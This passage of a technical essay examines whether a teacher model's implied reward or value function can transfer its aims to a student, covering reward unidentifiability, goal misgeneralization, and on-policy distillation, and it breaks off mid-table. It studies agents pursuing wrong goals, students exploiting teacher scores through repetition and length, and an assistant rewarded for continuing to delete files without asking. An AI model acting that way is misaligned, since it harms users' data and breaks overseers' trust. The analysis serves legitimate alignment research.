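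They also prove that no method based on any of the three models can guarantee that a reward learned in one environment will produce the right behaviour in another, even if the two differ only slightly and in a single state. In the worst case, the learned reward is as far from the true one as their measure allows. Their example is an agent on a slippery grid, where a step to the right lands straight ahead or on either diagonal, each with equal probability. One reward might give 3 points for landing straight ahead and 0 for either diagonal, while another gives −3 for straight ahead and 3 for either diagonal. Both average 1 point per step, so the agent behaves the same way under both. On a grid that isn't slippery, a step to the right earns 3 points under the first reward and loses 3 under the second.

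A change in the discount factor can do similar damage. Suppose an agent can go straight to its destination or stop at a halfway point. If we add $\gamma X$ to the reward for the first leg of the longer route and subtract $X$ from the second, the two changes cancel for an agent that discounts by $\gamma$. But if the original agent had $\gamma = 0.9$ and the new one has 0.95, the longer route loses $0.05X$ for the new agent. With $X = 100$, that's 5 points, which may be more than all the other differences between the routes.

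These are worst cases, and real rewards are presumably not chosen to mislead. Skalse and Abate note that a learner could do better if the true reward is probably simple and the learner prefers simple rewards. But this information doesn't come from the behaviour, and how much it helps depends on which simple rewards still fit the behaviour.

### Plain text, tools and stale scores

Most of this problem doesn't arise with plain text. Adding a given token to a given text always leads to the same next state, so no update can change where a token leads, and a bonus included in a token's reward stays valid. Shaping can only change the total reward by a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect which reply is best.

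This protection applies only if the student maximises the undiscounted total reward over the whole reply. If training discounts later tokens or stops counting reward partway through, the potentials no longer cancel and the choice of $v$ matters.

The problem returns when the model uses tools, because the next state then also depends on the computer. Suppose a teacher has learned to save files freely on a system that keeps every old version. It gives the save command a high probability partly because saving was harmless there. If the student works on a system that overwrites old versions, the same score encourages it to destroy data, although the teacher's aims might have called for caution. The teacher's probabilities depend on everything in the context, so the score may change if the text mentions the difference, but otherwise it stays the same.

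A developer could avoid stale scores by separating the immediate reward from the value of what usually follows, then recomputing that value for the new system. But the developer can't make this separation from the probabilities alone, and Cao and colleagues describe it as the fundamental challenge of inverse reinforcement learning.

### Places the teacher never goes

Even where the environment stays the same, behaviour is uninformative about situations that never arise. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise for soft-optimal agents, including those with infinitely many states and actions. They prove that adding a function $h$ to the reward leaves the agent's distribution over whole runs unchanged exactly when

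$$h = u + n$$

where $u$ is a shaping term and $n$ is zero everywhere the agent goes, apart from events of probability zero. Elsewhere $n$ can take any values. A reward that pays the assistant for leaking passwords fits its behaviour perfectly if no run ever brings it near a password.

This is the formal version of the off-distribution problem. The student's new situations are by definition ones the demonstrations didn't cover, and in those states the demonstrations don't constrain the reward at all. Collecting more runs of the same kind doesn't help. For rewards built as a weighted sum of known features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to one over the number of runs, but their measure leaves out errors that the behaviour can't reveal.

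"Never" has a strict meaning here. Soft-optimal agents give every action some probability, so they can all reach the same states. The states they never visit are those that no sequence of actions can reach from the starting states. For a chatbot, these are mainly conversations that begin with prompts outside the data. In practice, very rare states cause nearly the same problem. If a teacher takes some action once in a million runs, a dataset of 100,000 runs has only about a 10% chance of containing it.

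A developer who has the teacher itself, and not just its transcripts, can compute the probability it assigns to any text, and so can score a conversation about passwords. But if the teacher's own training never covered such conversations, the score only shows how the teacher extrapolates from the training it did have, which may or may not match what its developers intended.

One experiment showed how badly extrapolation can go. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, jumping over obstacles as skilfully as before. It had kept its abilities but pursued the wrong goal, which the researchers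 call goal misgeneralization. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made this failure much rarer.

The CoinRun agent trained on the correct reward, so nobody had to infer one. It still learned a different goal, because "get the coin" and "reach the end" led to the same actions in every training level. A student could likewise receive its teacher's exact reward and still learn a goal other than the intended one, if both goals lead to the same actions in all its training tasks.

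### Goals or mistakes?

All the results so far assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. Suppose a teacher tries to answer correctly but gets 17 × 24 wrong 60% of the time, always giving the same wrong answer. Someone who assumes the teacher is soft-optimal will conclude that its reward favours the wrong answer. A student that optimises the inferred reward will give the wrong answer every time, even if it could have done the multiplication.

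Skalse and Abate worked out how wrong the assumption can be before the result becomes unreliable. If the aim is to recover the full ranking of policies, both noisy models can have the wrong temperature but must otherwise be correct. If it's enough to recover the best policy, the Boltzmann-rational model works for any agent that gives every action some probability and is most likely to take the best one. A good teacher might meet this condition on most routine tasks, but does not meet it wherever its most likely action is a mistake, as with the multiplication.

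People make systematic mistakes of this kind, and language models learn from what people write. A second paper by the same authors, *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2025), gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits afterwards have a reward of 30. The person divides a reward by 2 if it is one step away and by 3 if it is two steps away. From home, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person joins. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home without exercising. The paper proves that behaviour with this kind of discounting doesn't contain enough information even to identify the best policy.

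A natural response is to infer the agent's way of planning together with its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this can't work from behaviour alone. They describe an agent by a reward and a planner, where the planner is whatever turns a reward into a policy. Any reward fits any policy, given a suitable planner. For an assistant that always asks before it deletes a file, three extreme explanations all fit:

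- It has no preferences at all, and its planner produces asking whatever the reward is.
- It wants to do exactly what it does. It gets a point for asking because asking is its policy, and it maximises this perfectly.
- It wants the opposite of what it does, and reliably picks the worst action by its own standards.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations, the usual defence against absurd ones, makes things worse. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy. The three extreme ones add only a short instruction to that, while a realistic account of someone's goals, biases and blind spots adds much more. Reversing both the reward and the planner in any realistic account also gives an explanation that produces the same policy and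 is longer by little more than two minus signs. The argument depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, and they acknowledge that it fails in some contrived languages.

This ambiguity is worse than the one from shaping, because observing the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily remove it. The agent could want the opposite of what it does and fail in every environment. In the worst case, a system that optimises the reward from the wrong explanation incurs at least half the maximum possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what counts as a sensible goal or a plausible mistake, and that they can't get these from observing behaviour alone. People apparently share many such assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational.

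The second extreme explanation is close to how people infer rewards from language models. Setting each action's reward to its log-probability rewards the agent for doing what it already does. Cao and colleagues observe that many methods do this implicitly, which amounts to assuming that the agent never looks ahead. Such a reward is mathematically valid, but it doesn't explain what the behaviour is for.

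The developers of a teacher have evidence besides its behaviour. They know what they trained it to do, may have written a specification, and can examine its internal workings. With this evidence they can reasonably count the wrong product as a mistake and asking first as a goal. But that judgement comes from the developers, and an outsider who has only the teacher's outputs has to guess.

### Watching the agent in more than one environment

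If the observer can assume that the agent is rational, varying the environment can reveal much more about its reward. For example, after the two buttons swap destinations, a single observation is enough to tell the rewards apart, because the assistant presses "proceed" under reward 1 and "ask" under reward 2.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the ambiguity about an agent's reward into two parts. Representational unidentifiability is a difference in units, such as stating a reward in cents instead of dollars, and has no consequences. Experimental unidentifiability arises because the agent hasn't yet faced a situation in which two rewards would lead to different behaviour. They prove that an experimenter who can freely choose how actions lead from state to state can eliminate experimental unidentifiability with a small,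 logarithmic number of experiments. The one exception is that no experiment can rule out an agent being indifferent to everything, because such an agent may behave in any way.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) gives a simple procedure for estimating a hidden reward from behaviour. It assumes that a person brings the same hidden reward to every task, and that each task adds a known reward of its own. In each state, the person can stay or move to a reference state worth zero. If the person stays when the task subtracts 0.5 points for staying, the hidden reward for that state must be at least 0.5. Each new task changes the amount subtracted so that the person's choice halves the range of possible rewards. Eight demonstrations narrow a range from −1 to 1 down to less than 0.01, for all the states at once. With a language model, the equivalent would be to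 vary how much it gains by skipping a confirmation and find the point at which it stops asking for one.

The guarantee disappears if the observer can't choose the tasks. When the same task keeps coming up, the hidden reward stays ambiguous, though the learner can still handle that task by imitation. For tasks that arrive in an arbitrary order, Amin and colleagues prove an upper limit on the total number of serious mistakes. The limit grows roughly with the square of the number of unknown quantities in the reward. The learner tends to make these mistakes on unfamiliar tasks, and it learns from each one because a person corrects it. Learning this way is acceptable when the mistakes are badly formatted documents, but much less so when an assistant has to decide whether to help with a weapon.

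Soft-optimal behaviour is more informative, so passive observation of two environments can be enough. Cao and colleagues prove that an agent's policies under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determine its reward up to a constant. Each environment gives a formula for the same reward in terms of its own unknown values, $v_1$ and $v_2$. Setting the two equal gives

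$$v_1(s) - \gamma_1 \mathbb{E}_1\big[v_1(s')\big] - v_2(s) + \gamma_2 \mathbb{E}_2\big[v_2(s')\big] = \alpha \log \frac{\pi_2(a \mid s)}{\pi_1(a \mid s)}$$

for every state and action. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, that makes $nk$ equations for $2n$ unknowns, which can suffice when there are at least two actions. It doesn't always, as *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains. If one shaping term in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward into the same false one, both environments fit the false reward too. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) works out conditions for two and three environments, and for two agents that share an environment but discount differently.

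These results suggest that a developer should run a teacher that uses tools on systems where the same commands have different consequences, and record how its choices change. This doesn't work for plain text, which has no such consequences to vary. The method also requires the teacher to predict correctly what its commands will do and to have the same goals in every system, and neither is certain. The rewards that Li and colleagues extracted from a single model changed with its instructions. If the teacher makes wrong predictions in an unfamiliar system, the developer again can't tell whether its choices reflect its goals or its mistakes.

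Another approach is to restrict the kind of reward the observer considers. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) required the reward to depend only on the state, not the action. This rules out reward 2, which is given for pressing a button, and keeps reward 1. They proved that, under certain conditions on the environment, this method recovers a state-only reward up to a constant. To test the method, they learned a reward from one simulated body or maze and used it to train a new agent in another, such as a four-legged robot with two legs disabled. The state-only rewards carried over to the changed settings, but rewards that could also depend on actions did not.

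Restricting the reward to states suits a robot that has to reach a place. It suits alignment less well, because being honest, or asking before a deletion, depends partly on how the assistant acts and not only on the outcome. We could include the history of actions in the state so that a state-only reward could cover such aims, but then the restriction would no longer exclude anything. Plain text already has this problem, because the state contains every token the model has written.

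## Is training on a teacher's reward different from imitating the teacher?

Even if nobody can identify a teacher's true reward, training on a reward that fits its behaviour might still produce a better student than imitation. The two methods have nearly the same goal, so any advantage would depend mostly on the details of training.

### Two forms of one objective

A soft-optimal agent maximises its expected reward plus a bonus for randomness, which is $\alpha$ times the entropy of its policy. Suppose a student $\pi$ does this with the endogenous reward of a teacher $\pi_T$, which for a whole reply adds up to $\alpha \log \pi_T(y \mid x) + V(x)$. Entropy is the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, so the student maximises

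$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\alpha \log \pi_T(y \mid x) - \alpha \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] + V(x) \;=\; V(x) - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_T)$$

The student cannot change $V(x)$, so it can raise its score only by reducing its KL divergence from the teacher. The best possible student therefore has the teacher's policy. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* derives the same identity for single tokens. On-policy distillation minimises the same divergence, so the proposal by Li and colleagues, with the bonus included, is on-policy distillation.

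A weaker bonus gives a different result. The toy assistant that answers in two words shows how:

| Reply | Teacher, and student with the full bonus | Student with half the bonus | Student with no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ask first" | 64% | 87% | 100% |
| "Ask later" | 24% | 12% | 0% |
| "Delete now" | 6% | 0.7% | 0% |
| "Delete later" | 6% | 0.7% | 0% |

Halving the bonus squares the teacher's probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. With no bonus, the best student always gives the teacher's single most likely reply. Here that makes the student more careful than its teacher, but it could also make the student less careful. Suppose a teacher asks before deleting 60% of the time, in twenty wordings with a 3% chance each, and runs one particular delete command the other 40% of the time. The delete command is the most likely single reply, so a student with no bonus would always delete.

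Whatever the strength of the bonus, the reward is derived from the teacher's probabilities, so it contains no more information about the teacher's aims than they do. (The logits also contain arbitrary constants, but these cancel over a whole reply.) Suppose one teacher asks before deleting in order to protect the user, and another asks out of habit. If they give the same probabilities for every text, they have the same reward and produce the same student. If their probabilities differ in some unusual situation, their rewards differ there too, but a student that copied the probabilities in that situation would also learn the difference.

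Any information beyond what the teacher provides has to come from another source. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (Yu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate reward $r$ to the objective and shows that the best student then follows the teacher's distribution multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$. This student's preferences can differ from the teacher's, but only because of $r$.

### Subtracting a reference policy

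In ordinary on-policy distillation, training on the log-ratio reward, which compares the teacher with a reference policy, adds nothing to imitating the teacher. Yang and colleagues show that the distillation objective equals this reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the reference, with equal weight on the two terms. The reference appears in both terms with opposite signs and cancels, so any model could serve as the reference without changing the result.

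It stops cancelling when the developer multiplies the reward by some $\lambda$ other than 1. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* derives the optimum for a single token, which that 2026 paper writes as

$$\log \pi^* = \lambda \log \pi_T + (1-\lambda)\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}} - \log Z$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. If the reference asks before deleting 50% of the time and the teacher 98.2%, the best student asks 88% of the time at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 99.3% at $\lambda = 1.25$. Above 1, the student continues past the teacher in the direction that leads from the reference to the teacher. If the reference is the teacher before its last round of training, this does add information, because it shows what that training changed.

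Yang and colleagues tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student and a teacher they had trained from the same model by reinforcement learning on mathematics. On four sets of competition problems, the teacher averaged 46.0%, a student trained by ordinary on-policy distillation averaged 46.5%, and a student trained with $\lambda = 1.25$ averaged 48.0%. With $\lambda = 1.5$, training could become unstable and performance could drop. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student was exploiting tokens whose log-ratios were too large because of bias.

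### What a small student gives up

A student with enough capacity can match its teacher exactly, and then both methods lead to the same policy. Most students are smaller than their teachers and can't match them exactly. How they differ from their teachers depends on which direction of the KL divergence training minimises, because the divergence isn't symmetric. Imitating the teacher's text minimises the divergence from teacher to student, measured on what the teacher writes, while reward training with the full bonus minimises the divergence from student to teacher, measured on what the student writes.

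Suppose that before clearing out a folder, a teacher makes a backup 49.5% of the time, asks the user 49.5% of the time, and does neither 1% of the time. A small student can't learn both routines without mixing them up. If it attempts both, it does each a third of the time and neither a third of the time. If it commits to backups, it makes one 98% of the time, asks 1% of the time, and does neither 1% of the time.

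| Divergence that training minimises | Student attempts both | Student commits to backups |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher to student (imitation of text) | 0.36 | 1.59 |
| Student to teacher (reward training) | 0.91 | 0.63 |

Imitation favours the student that attempts both, because the first divergence is large when the student rarely does something the teacher often does. Reward training favours the student that commits to backups, because the second divergence is large when the student often does something the teacher rarely does. In this example, reward training is much safer, though the student almost stops asking.

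Neither divergence measures which habits matter, so a small student could just as well drop an important one. Yu and colleagues cite evidence of this from self-distillation, where the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt. Training a student to match such a teacher tends to make it express less doubt and check itself less, which leaves its reasoning shorter and overconfident.

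Scoring the student's own text helps, at least for ability. Yang and colleagues used a 30-billion-parameter teacher that averaged 59.7% on the four sets of problems. A 1.7-billion-parameter student started at 8.8% and reached 13.5% by imitating the teacher's text and 23.1% by on-policy distillation. A 4-billion-parameter student started at 15.4% and reached 35.1% and 42.6% respectively.

### Do errors accumulate more slowly?

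Li and colleagues argue that reward training has a further advantage over long replies. Their Theorem 2 compares two models with the expert whose text they learn from. One model, $\hat\pi$, has learned by next-token prediction. The other, $\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}$, maximises the endogenous reward computed from $\hat\pi$. With $\varepsilon$ and $H$ as in Theorem 1 (the largest error in any token's log-probability, and the length of a reply), the theorem limits how much true reward each model loses relative to the expert:

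$$\text{loss of } \hat\pi \lesssim H^2 \varepsilon, \qquad \text{loss of } \pi_{\mathrm{RL}} \lesssim H \varepsilon$$

Doubling the length of a reply quadruples the first limit but doubles the second. Like Theorem 1, this result assumes a soft-optimal expert. It also assumes that each token's reward is between 0 and 1 and that reinforcement learning finds the best policy exactly.

The first limit is quadratic because early mistakes affect every later token. An error of $\varepsilon$ at each step can count once at the first token, twice at the second and so on, which adds up to about $H^2\varepsilon/2$. The second limit comes from comparing whole replies. The learned reward of any reply differs from its true reward by at most $\alpha H \varepsilon$, up to a constant for the prompt. By definition, $\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}$ earns at least as much learned reward as the expert, so its true reward can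 be lower than the expert's only because of errors in scoring the two policies' replies, which total at most $2\alpha H \varepsilon$.

However, $\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}$ maximises the reward without the entropy bonus. With the full bonus, the optimum would be $\hat\pi$ itself, and training would change nothing. The whole advantage in Theorem 2 therefore comes from always giving the most likely reply instead of sampling. That can earn more reward, since even the expert sometimes samples a poor reply, but it requires no knowledge of the expert's aims beyond what imitation has already learned. The theorem also has little bearing on a separate, smaller student. Such a student could train on the teacher's exact scores, but its main difficulty would be finding and representing a good policy, and the theorem assumes this difficulty doesn't arise.

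Li and colleagues also prove that a second round of the process returns the same policy. $\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is already optimal for the reward it trained on, and it is also optimal for a reward computed from $\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}$ itself, because if a model always gives one reply, that reply is also its most likely one. Real training usually stops before the optimum, so a second round might still change the model, but only by moving it further towards the same reply.

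Imitation is also probably not as bad as the quadratic limit suggests. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses how many demonstrations a learner needs when it imitates an expert using the same training loss as language models. The paper proves that the lost reward grows only linearly with $H$ if the expert never acts randomly and the learner uses the same parameters at every step. The proof considers whole runs instead of single steps. If the learner departs from the expert in 1% of runs, it can lose at most 1% of the maximum total reward, however early the departures happen.

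For experts that act randomly, as language models do, the number of demonstrations may have to grow with $H^2$. But in the worst case this is true of every imitation method, including those that ask the expert for advice in states the learner reaches. Foster and colleagues mostly assume that the learner can represent the expert's policy, which a small student may not be able to do. They also mention earlier results in which learners do better if they know how their environment works, as every learner does with plain text. So reward training may have an advantage on long replies, but the $H^2$ growth for imitation isn't enough to establish it.

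### A model as its own teacher

To test their theorem, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, using a frozen copy of the same model to provide the reward. The trained model averaged 38.8% on five benchmarks, up from 33.0%, with gains ranging from 1.4 points on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, to 10.7 points on Minerva. In the example they print, the original model fails to solve a problem and drifts into nonsense and Python code, while the trained model solves it concisely.

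With no separate teacher, the gain is what we would expect if training made the model's better replies more frequent. As in the RM-Bench test, later tokens counted for less, which the theorem doesn't cover. Responses could be up to 1,024 tokens long, but each token had 5% less weight than the one before, so the hundredth had less than 1% of the weight of the first.

*Gains and Collapse* found a similar effect with separate teachers. On-policy distillation raised a 1.5-billion-parameter student's score from 20.9% to 37.1% on three years of AIME problems, close to its teacher's 39.3%. But when the researchers gave the original student up to 1,024 attempts at a problem, it solved every problem that the trained student could solve. The training had made correct solutions more likely without adding any the student couldn't already produce. If dispositions work the same way, this method would strengthen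 careful behaviour that a student sometimes shows, but would do little for a student that never shows it.

### When the teacher's scores mislead

In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores text that it would rarely write itself. In another run in *Gains and Collapse*, a Qwen3 teacher with 4 billion parameters scored the responses of an untuned student with 1.7 billion. The student's accuracy rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, but 99.4% of its responses ran to the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. Of the teacher's own responses, 2.1% hit the limit and none were severely repetitive.

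The problem was visible before training began. Among the original student's responses, the groups that the teacher scored highest were longer and more repetitive than the rest, and hardly ever correct. With a different teacher and student, higher scores did go with shorter and more accurate responses. A teacher can therefore behave well and still score responses badly.

*Mismatch Matters* (2026) helps explain why. The researchers took responses in which a student had started repeating itself, cut them off 200 tokens later and had a Qwen3-8B teacher continue them. The teacher continued the repetition in 93% of cases. Repetitive text is most likely to be followed by more repetition, so the teacher scores repetition highly. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes a related problem with faulty reasoning, where the teacher splits its probability between continuing the error and backtracking.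 *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the teacher is less often able to complete a solution correctly when the faulty part is longer.

This is consistent with the mathematics, since the ideal student still has the teacher's policy and rarely falls into loops. But Yang and colleagues point out that common implementations use only each token's immediate score and ignore its effect on later tokens. A student then receives only a small penalty for a token that leads into a loop, and the tokens inside the loop score well.

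Researchers disagree about what else makes responses grow longer. Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying OPD*, blame an objective that implicitly favours long, repetitive text. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) attributes the growth to teachers and students using different tokens to end a reply. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points to averaging scores over tokens. If a 100-token response averages −0.5 per token, adding 900 tokens that score zero raises the average to −0.05 without improving the answer. The same paper also found that some students instead learned to stop early, producing very short responses that the teacher scored well.

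The same problem occurs in larger models. In *SimpleOPD* (2026), Qwen3.5-35B-A3B grew more verbose during distillation and its task performance fell. Fairly simple measures help. *Gains and Collapse* raised average accuracy from 10.2% to 13.2% by training only on responses that stayed under the length limit. Starting from a student already trained on written solutions gave 16.4% and avoided the collapse. Luo and colleagues report an average improvement of 7.2% from keeping the student close to a reference policy and mixing in other training text.

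These experiments are about reasoning, but they suggest a risk for alignment. If a student has started deleting files without asking, even a careful teacher may predict that the reply will keep deleting them, and so reward the student for continuing. A developer would have to check how the teacher scores such replies, because good behaviour in the teacher's own replies is weak evidence of how it will score the student's.

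### Weighting advice by its effect on the student

Training on a good teacher's scores can also make a student worse. If we read the teacher's log-probabilities as Q-values, a token's score measures how good that token would be if the teacher wrote the rest of the reply, but in practice the student writes it. Suppose the teacher always solves a problem with a shortcut that works for the student only 20% of the time, while the slower method works for the student 60% of the time. If distillation raises the student's use of the shortcut from 10% to 30%, the student's success rate falls from 56% to 48%.

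Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) prove in *When to Follow the Teacher* that a small step towards a better teacher can lower the student's reward, and that adding an ordinary reinforcement learning term to the objective doesn't always prevent this. They also took 512 student responses to mathematics problems, replaced one token in each with the teacher's top choice, and let the student finish. At the point where the two models disagreed most, the swap turned a wrong answer into a right one in 9.6% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.8%. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since replacing any token can change the rest of the response.

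Their method, advantage-based on-policy distillation, weights each token the teacher suggests by its advantage for the student:

$$A^S(s,a) = Q^S(s,a) - V^S(s)$$

$Q^S$ is the expected task reward if the student adds token $a$ and then finishes the reply itself, and $V^S$ is the expected reward if the student also chooses that token itself. Advice makes the suggested token more likely when its advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. Trying out every suggestion would take a lot of compute, so the method estimates the average effect from ordinary student responses and whether their final answers were correct.

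This method reached 35.0% on AIME 2024 with a 1.7-billion-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher, compared with 32.6% for the better of two standard forms of on-policy distillation and 22.3% for reinforcement learning alone. But it was slightly behind on another set of competition problems and on a test of programming in several languages. In a self-distillation experiment on 50 biology questions, it lowered one model's score from 36% to 32%, while standard self-distillation raised it to 44%.

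*On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule. When an answer is correct, the rule keeps only the teacher's scores that make the answer's tokens more likely, and when it is wrong, only those that make them less likely. This discarded 40% to 50% of the scores throughout training. A 4-billion-parameter student averaged 49.1% on six benchmarks, against 47.8% with ordinary on-policy distillation and 50.4% for its teacher. Training on only the scores that the rule would discard still improved the student from 42.0% to 44.6%, so scores that conflict with the outcome have some value.

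Unlike the endogenous reward, both methods use information from outside the teacher about whether the student succeeded. In mathematics, a program can check this. To use these methods for alignment, a developer would need a comparable check on whether the student had served the teacher's aims, and so would already have to know those aims.

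## What have methods that transfer a teacher's value signal achieved?

Three other methods take their extra signal from the teacher alone, so they need no outside check on the student's success. One uses the teacher's value function, and two use the change that a round of training made to the teacher's probabilities. We can judge how much of a teacher's aims each method could transfer by working out the student's optimum, which is the policy the student would reach if training worked perfectly. Benchmark scores don't reveal this policy.

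### Adding the teacher's values to a preference loss

The data for DPO show which of two replies is better, but not by how much. Kwon and colleagues wanted to give small students more guidance than this. Their method, Teacher Value-based Knowledge Distillation (TVKD), uses a larger teacher that has already been through DPO. It treats the teacher's logits as Q-values, computes the value $V_T$ of each state from them, and scores every token by how much it changes that value:

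$$\psi(s,a) = V_T(s') - V_T(s)$$

For a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$, the student $\pi_\theta$ minimises $-\log \sigma(M)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and

$$M = \sum_{y^+}\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - w\,\psi(s,a)\big) \;-\; \sum_{y^-}\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - w\,\psi(s,a)\big)$$

Each sum runs over the tokens of one reply, and $w$ sets the teacher's influence. The full version also divides the student's probabilities by those of a reference policy, as DPO does. Subtracting the teacher's score means that when the teacher scores the preferred reply highly, the student has to raise that reply's probability further to reach the same loss.

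In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B taught the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B. Both first trained on 10,000 examples of instructions and responses. The student then trained on one of two sets of preference pairs, DPO-MIX-7K or HelpSteer2. The table gives scores on MT-Bench, for which GPT-4o mini graded answers to chat questions out of 10. ADPA is an earlier method that scores the student by how preference training changed the teacher.

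| Student's training after instructions | DPO-MIX-7K | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.56 | 3.43 |
| On-policy distillation | 3.52 | 3.41 |
| DPO | 3.70 | 3.77 |
| ADPA | 3.73 | 3.57 |
| TVKD | 3.97 | 3.98 |
| (The teacher itself) | 5.74 | 5.63 |

TVKD did best on both datasets, but it closed only 13% and 11% of the gap between the DPO student and the teacher. With three other pairs of models, it beat DPO by 0.01, 0.10 and 0.11 points. The tables give no margins of error, so it's hard to tell whether the smaller differences are real. On-policy distillation did no better than stopping after instruction training, but Kwon and colleagues gave it only one round of student text, whereas the method normally uses fresh student text throughout training.

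### A guarantee that works against transfer

Kwon and colleagues present TVKD as a form of potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. They consider this an advantage because the teacher then can't pull the student away from the preferences in the data. Adding the teacher's log-probabilities to the reward can change the best policy, and it also performed worse in their experiments, with an MT-Bench score of 3.43 on DPO-MIX-7K.

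However, this guarantee defeats the purpose of transferring the teacher's aims. If the optimum is the same with or without the teacher, nothing in it comes from the teacher. Two teachers with opposite preferences would have the same ideal student, whose preferences would come entirely from the dataset. The teacher's scores could still help the student learn faster, or help a small student that never gets close to the optimum. Those are sensible goals for a method meant to improve chat quality, but achieving them doesn't require transferring the teacher's values.

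### The value at the end of a reply

Because the teacher's scores are shaping terms, only the first and last values survive over a whole reply:

$$\sum_t \psi(s_t,a_t) = V_T(\text{end of reply}) - V_T(\text{prompt})$$

Both replies in a pair have the same prompt, so its value cancels too. That leaves

$$M = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)} - w\big(V_T(\text{end of } y^+) - V_T(\text{end of } y^-)\big)$$

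The teacher's only contribution is the difference between its values at the ends of the two replies.

In theory, a finished reply has a value of zero. The teacher's values then add the same total to both replies being compared, so they cancel out and TVKD is identical to DPO. Suppose the teacher's value is 0.7 at the prompt, 0.9 after "Ask" and 0.5 after "Delete". "Ask first" gains 0.2 on its first word and loses 0.9 on its last, for a total of −0.7. "Delete now" loses 0.2 and then 0.5, which also makes −0.7. A complete account would include the teacher's reward at the end, which would offset the final drop in value by more for the better reply. TVKD leaves out that reward and uses only the changes in value, so the total favours neither reply.

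In practice, TVKD computes values from logits, and a model produces logits after the last token of a reply just as it does after any other. Nothing forces the resulting value to be zero. If it varies between replies, the shaping theorem doesn't apply, and we can work out what happens instead. The expected loss is lowest when $M$ equals the log-odds that people prefer $y^+$. In the Bradley-Terry model, those log-odds are the difference between the rewards $r$ that people implicitly give the two replies. Solving for the student, and including the reference policy, gives

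$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) + w\,V_T(\text{end of } y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The teacher's value at the end of a reply acts as an extra reward for the whole reply. Suppose people prefer "Ask first" to "Delete now" 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. With $\beta = w = 1$ and a reference policy that is equally likely to give either reply, DPO's ideal student asks first 73% of the time. If the teacher's end value is 0 for "Ask first" and 2 for "Delete now", TVKD's ideal student asks first 27% of the time.

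Kwon and colleagues miss this in their Appendix C.2 proof. They correctly derive the value at the end minus the value at the start, but then state that this difference depends only on the start and end states and "not on the specific actions taken". That can be true on a grid, where many routes lead to the same square, but in text the end state is the entire reply, so different replies always have different end states. They also stress in their slides that $V$ depends on the state and not on the action, although a state in this setting includes every action so far. In deriving the loss, they set the student's final value to zero, but not the teacher's.

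### Do the end values vary?

Several of Kwon and colleagues' results suggest that the end values are not all zero. Performance was best at $w = 0.7$ and dropped at lower and higher settings. If the end values were all zero, changing $w$ would make no difference beyond random variation between runs.

The choice of teacher also mattered. On HelpSteer2, the student scored 3.98 with a teacher trained with DPO, but 3.73 with one trained only on instructions. A student trained with plain DPO and no teacher scored 3.77. So the benefit seems to depend on the teacher's preference training, which would make sense if the end value carries some information about which replies the teacher learned to favour.

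But the end value is an odd source for that information, because it depends on the level of the logits, the free constant that training on probabilities doesn't determine. Two teachers that behave identically on every prompt could have different end values, and would then produce students with different preferences. Any gain TVKD gets from the end value must come from regularities in how real networks set this constant. Kwon and colleagues don't investigate these regularities.

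TVKD computes a teacher score for every token, but these scores affect the gradient of the loss only through the weight given to each pair of replies. Within a pair, training raises the log-probability of every token in the preferred reply with equal weight. The student therefore can't learn from the teacher's scores which words made the reply good.

### Accuracies below a coin toss

Kwon and colleagues also tested whether the teacher's values agree with the preferences in the data. They scored the replies in each pair in three ways and reported how often each score identified the preferred reply:

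| Score | Accuracy |
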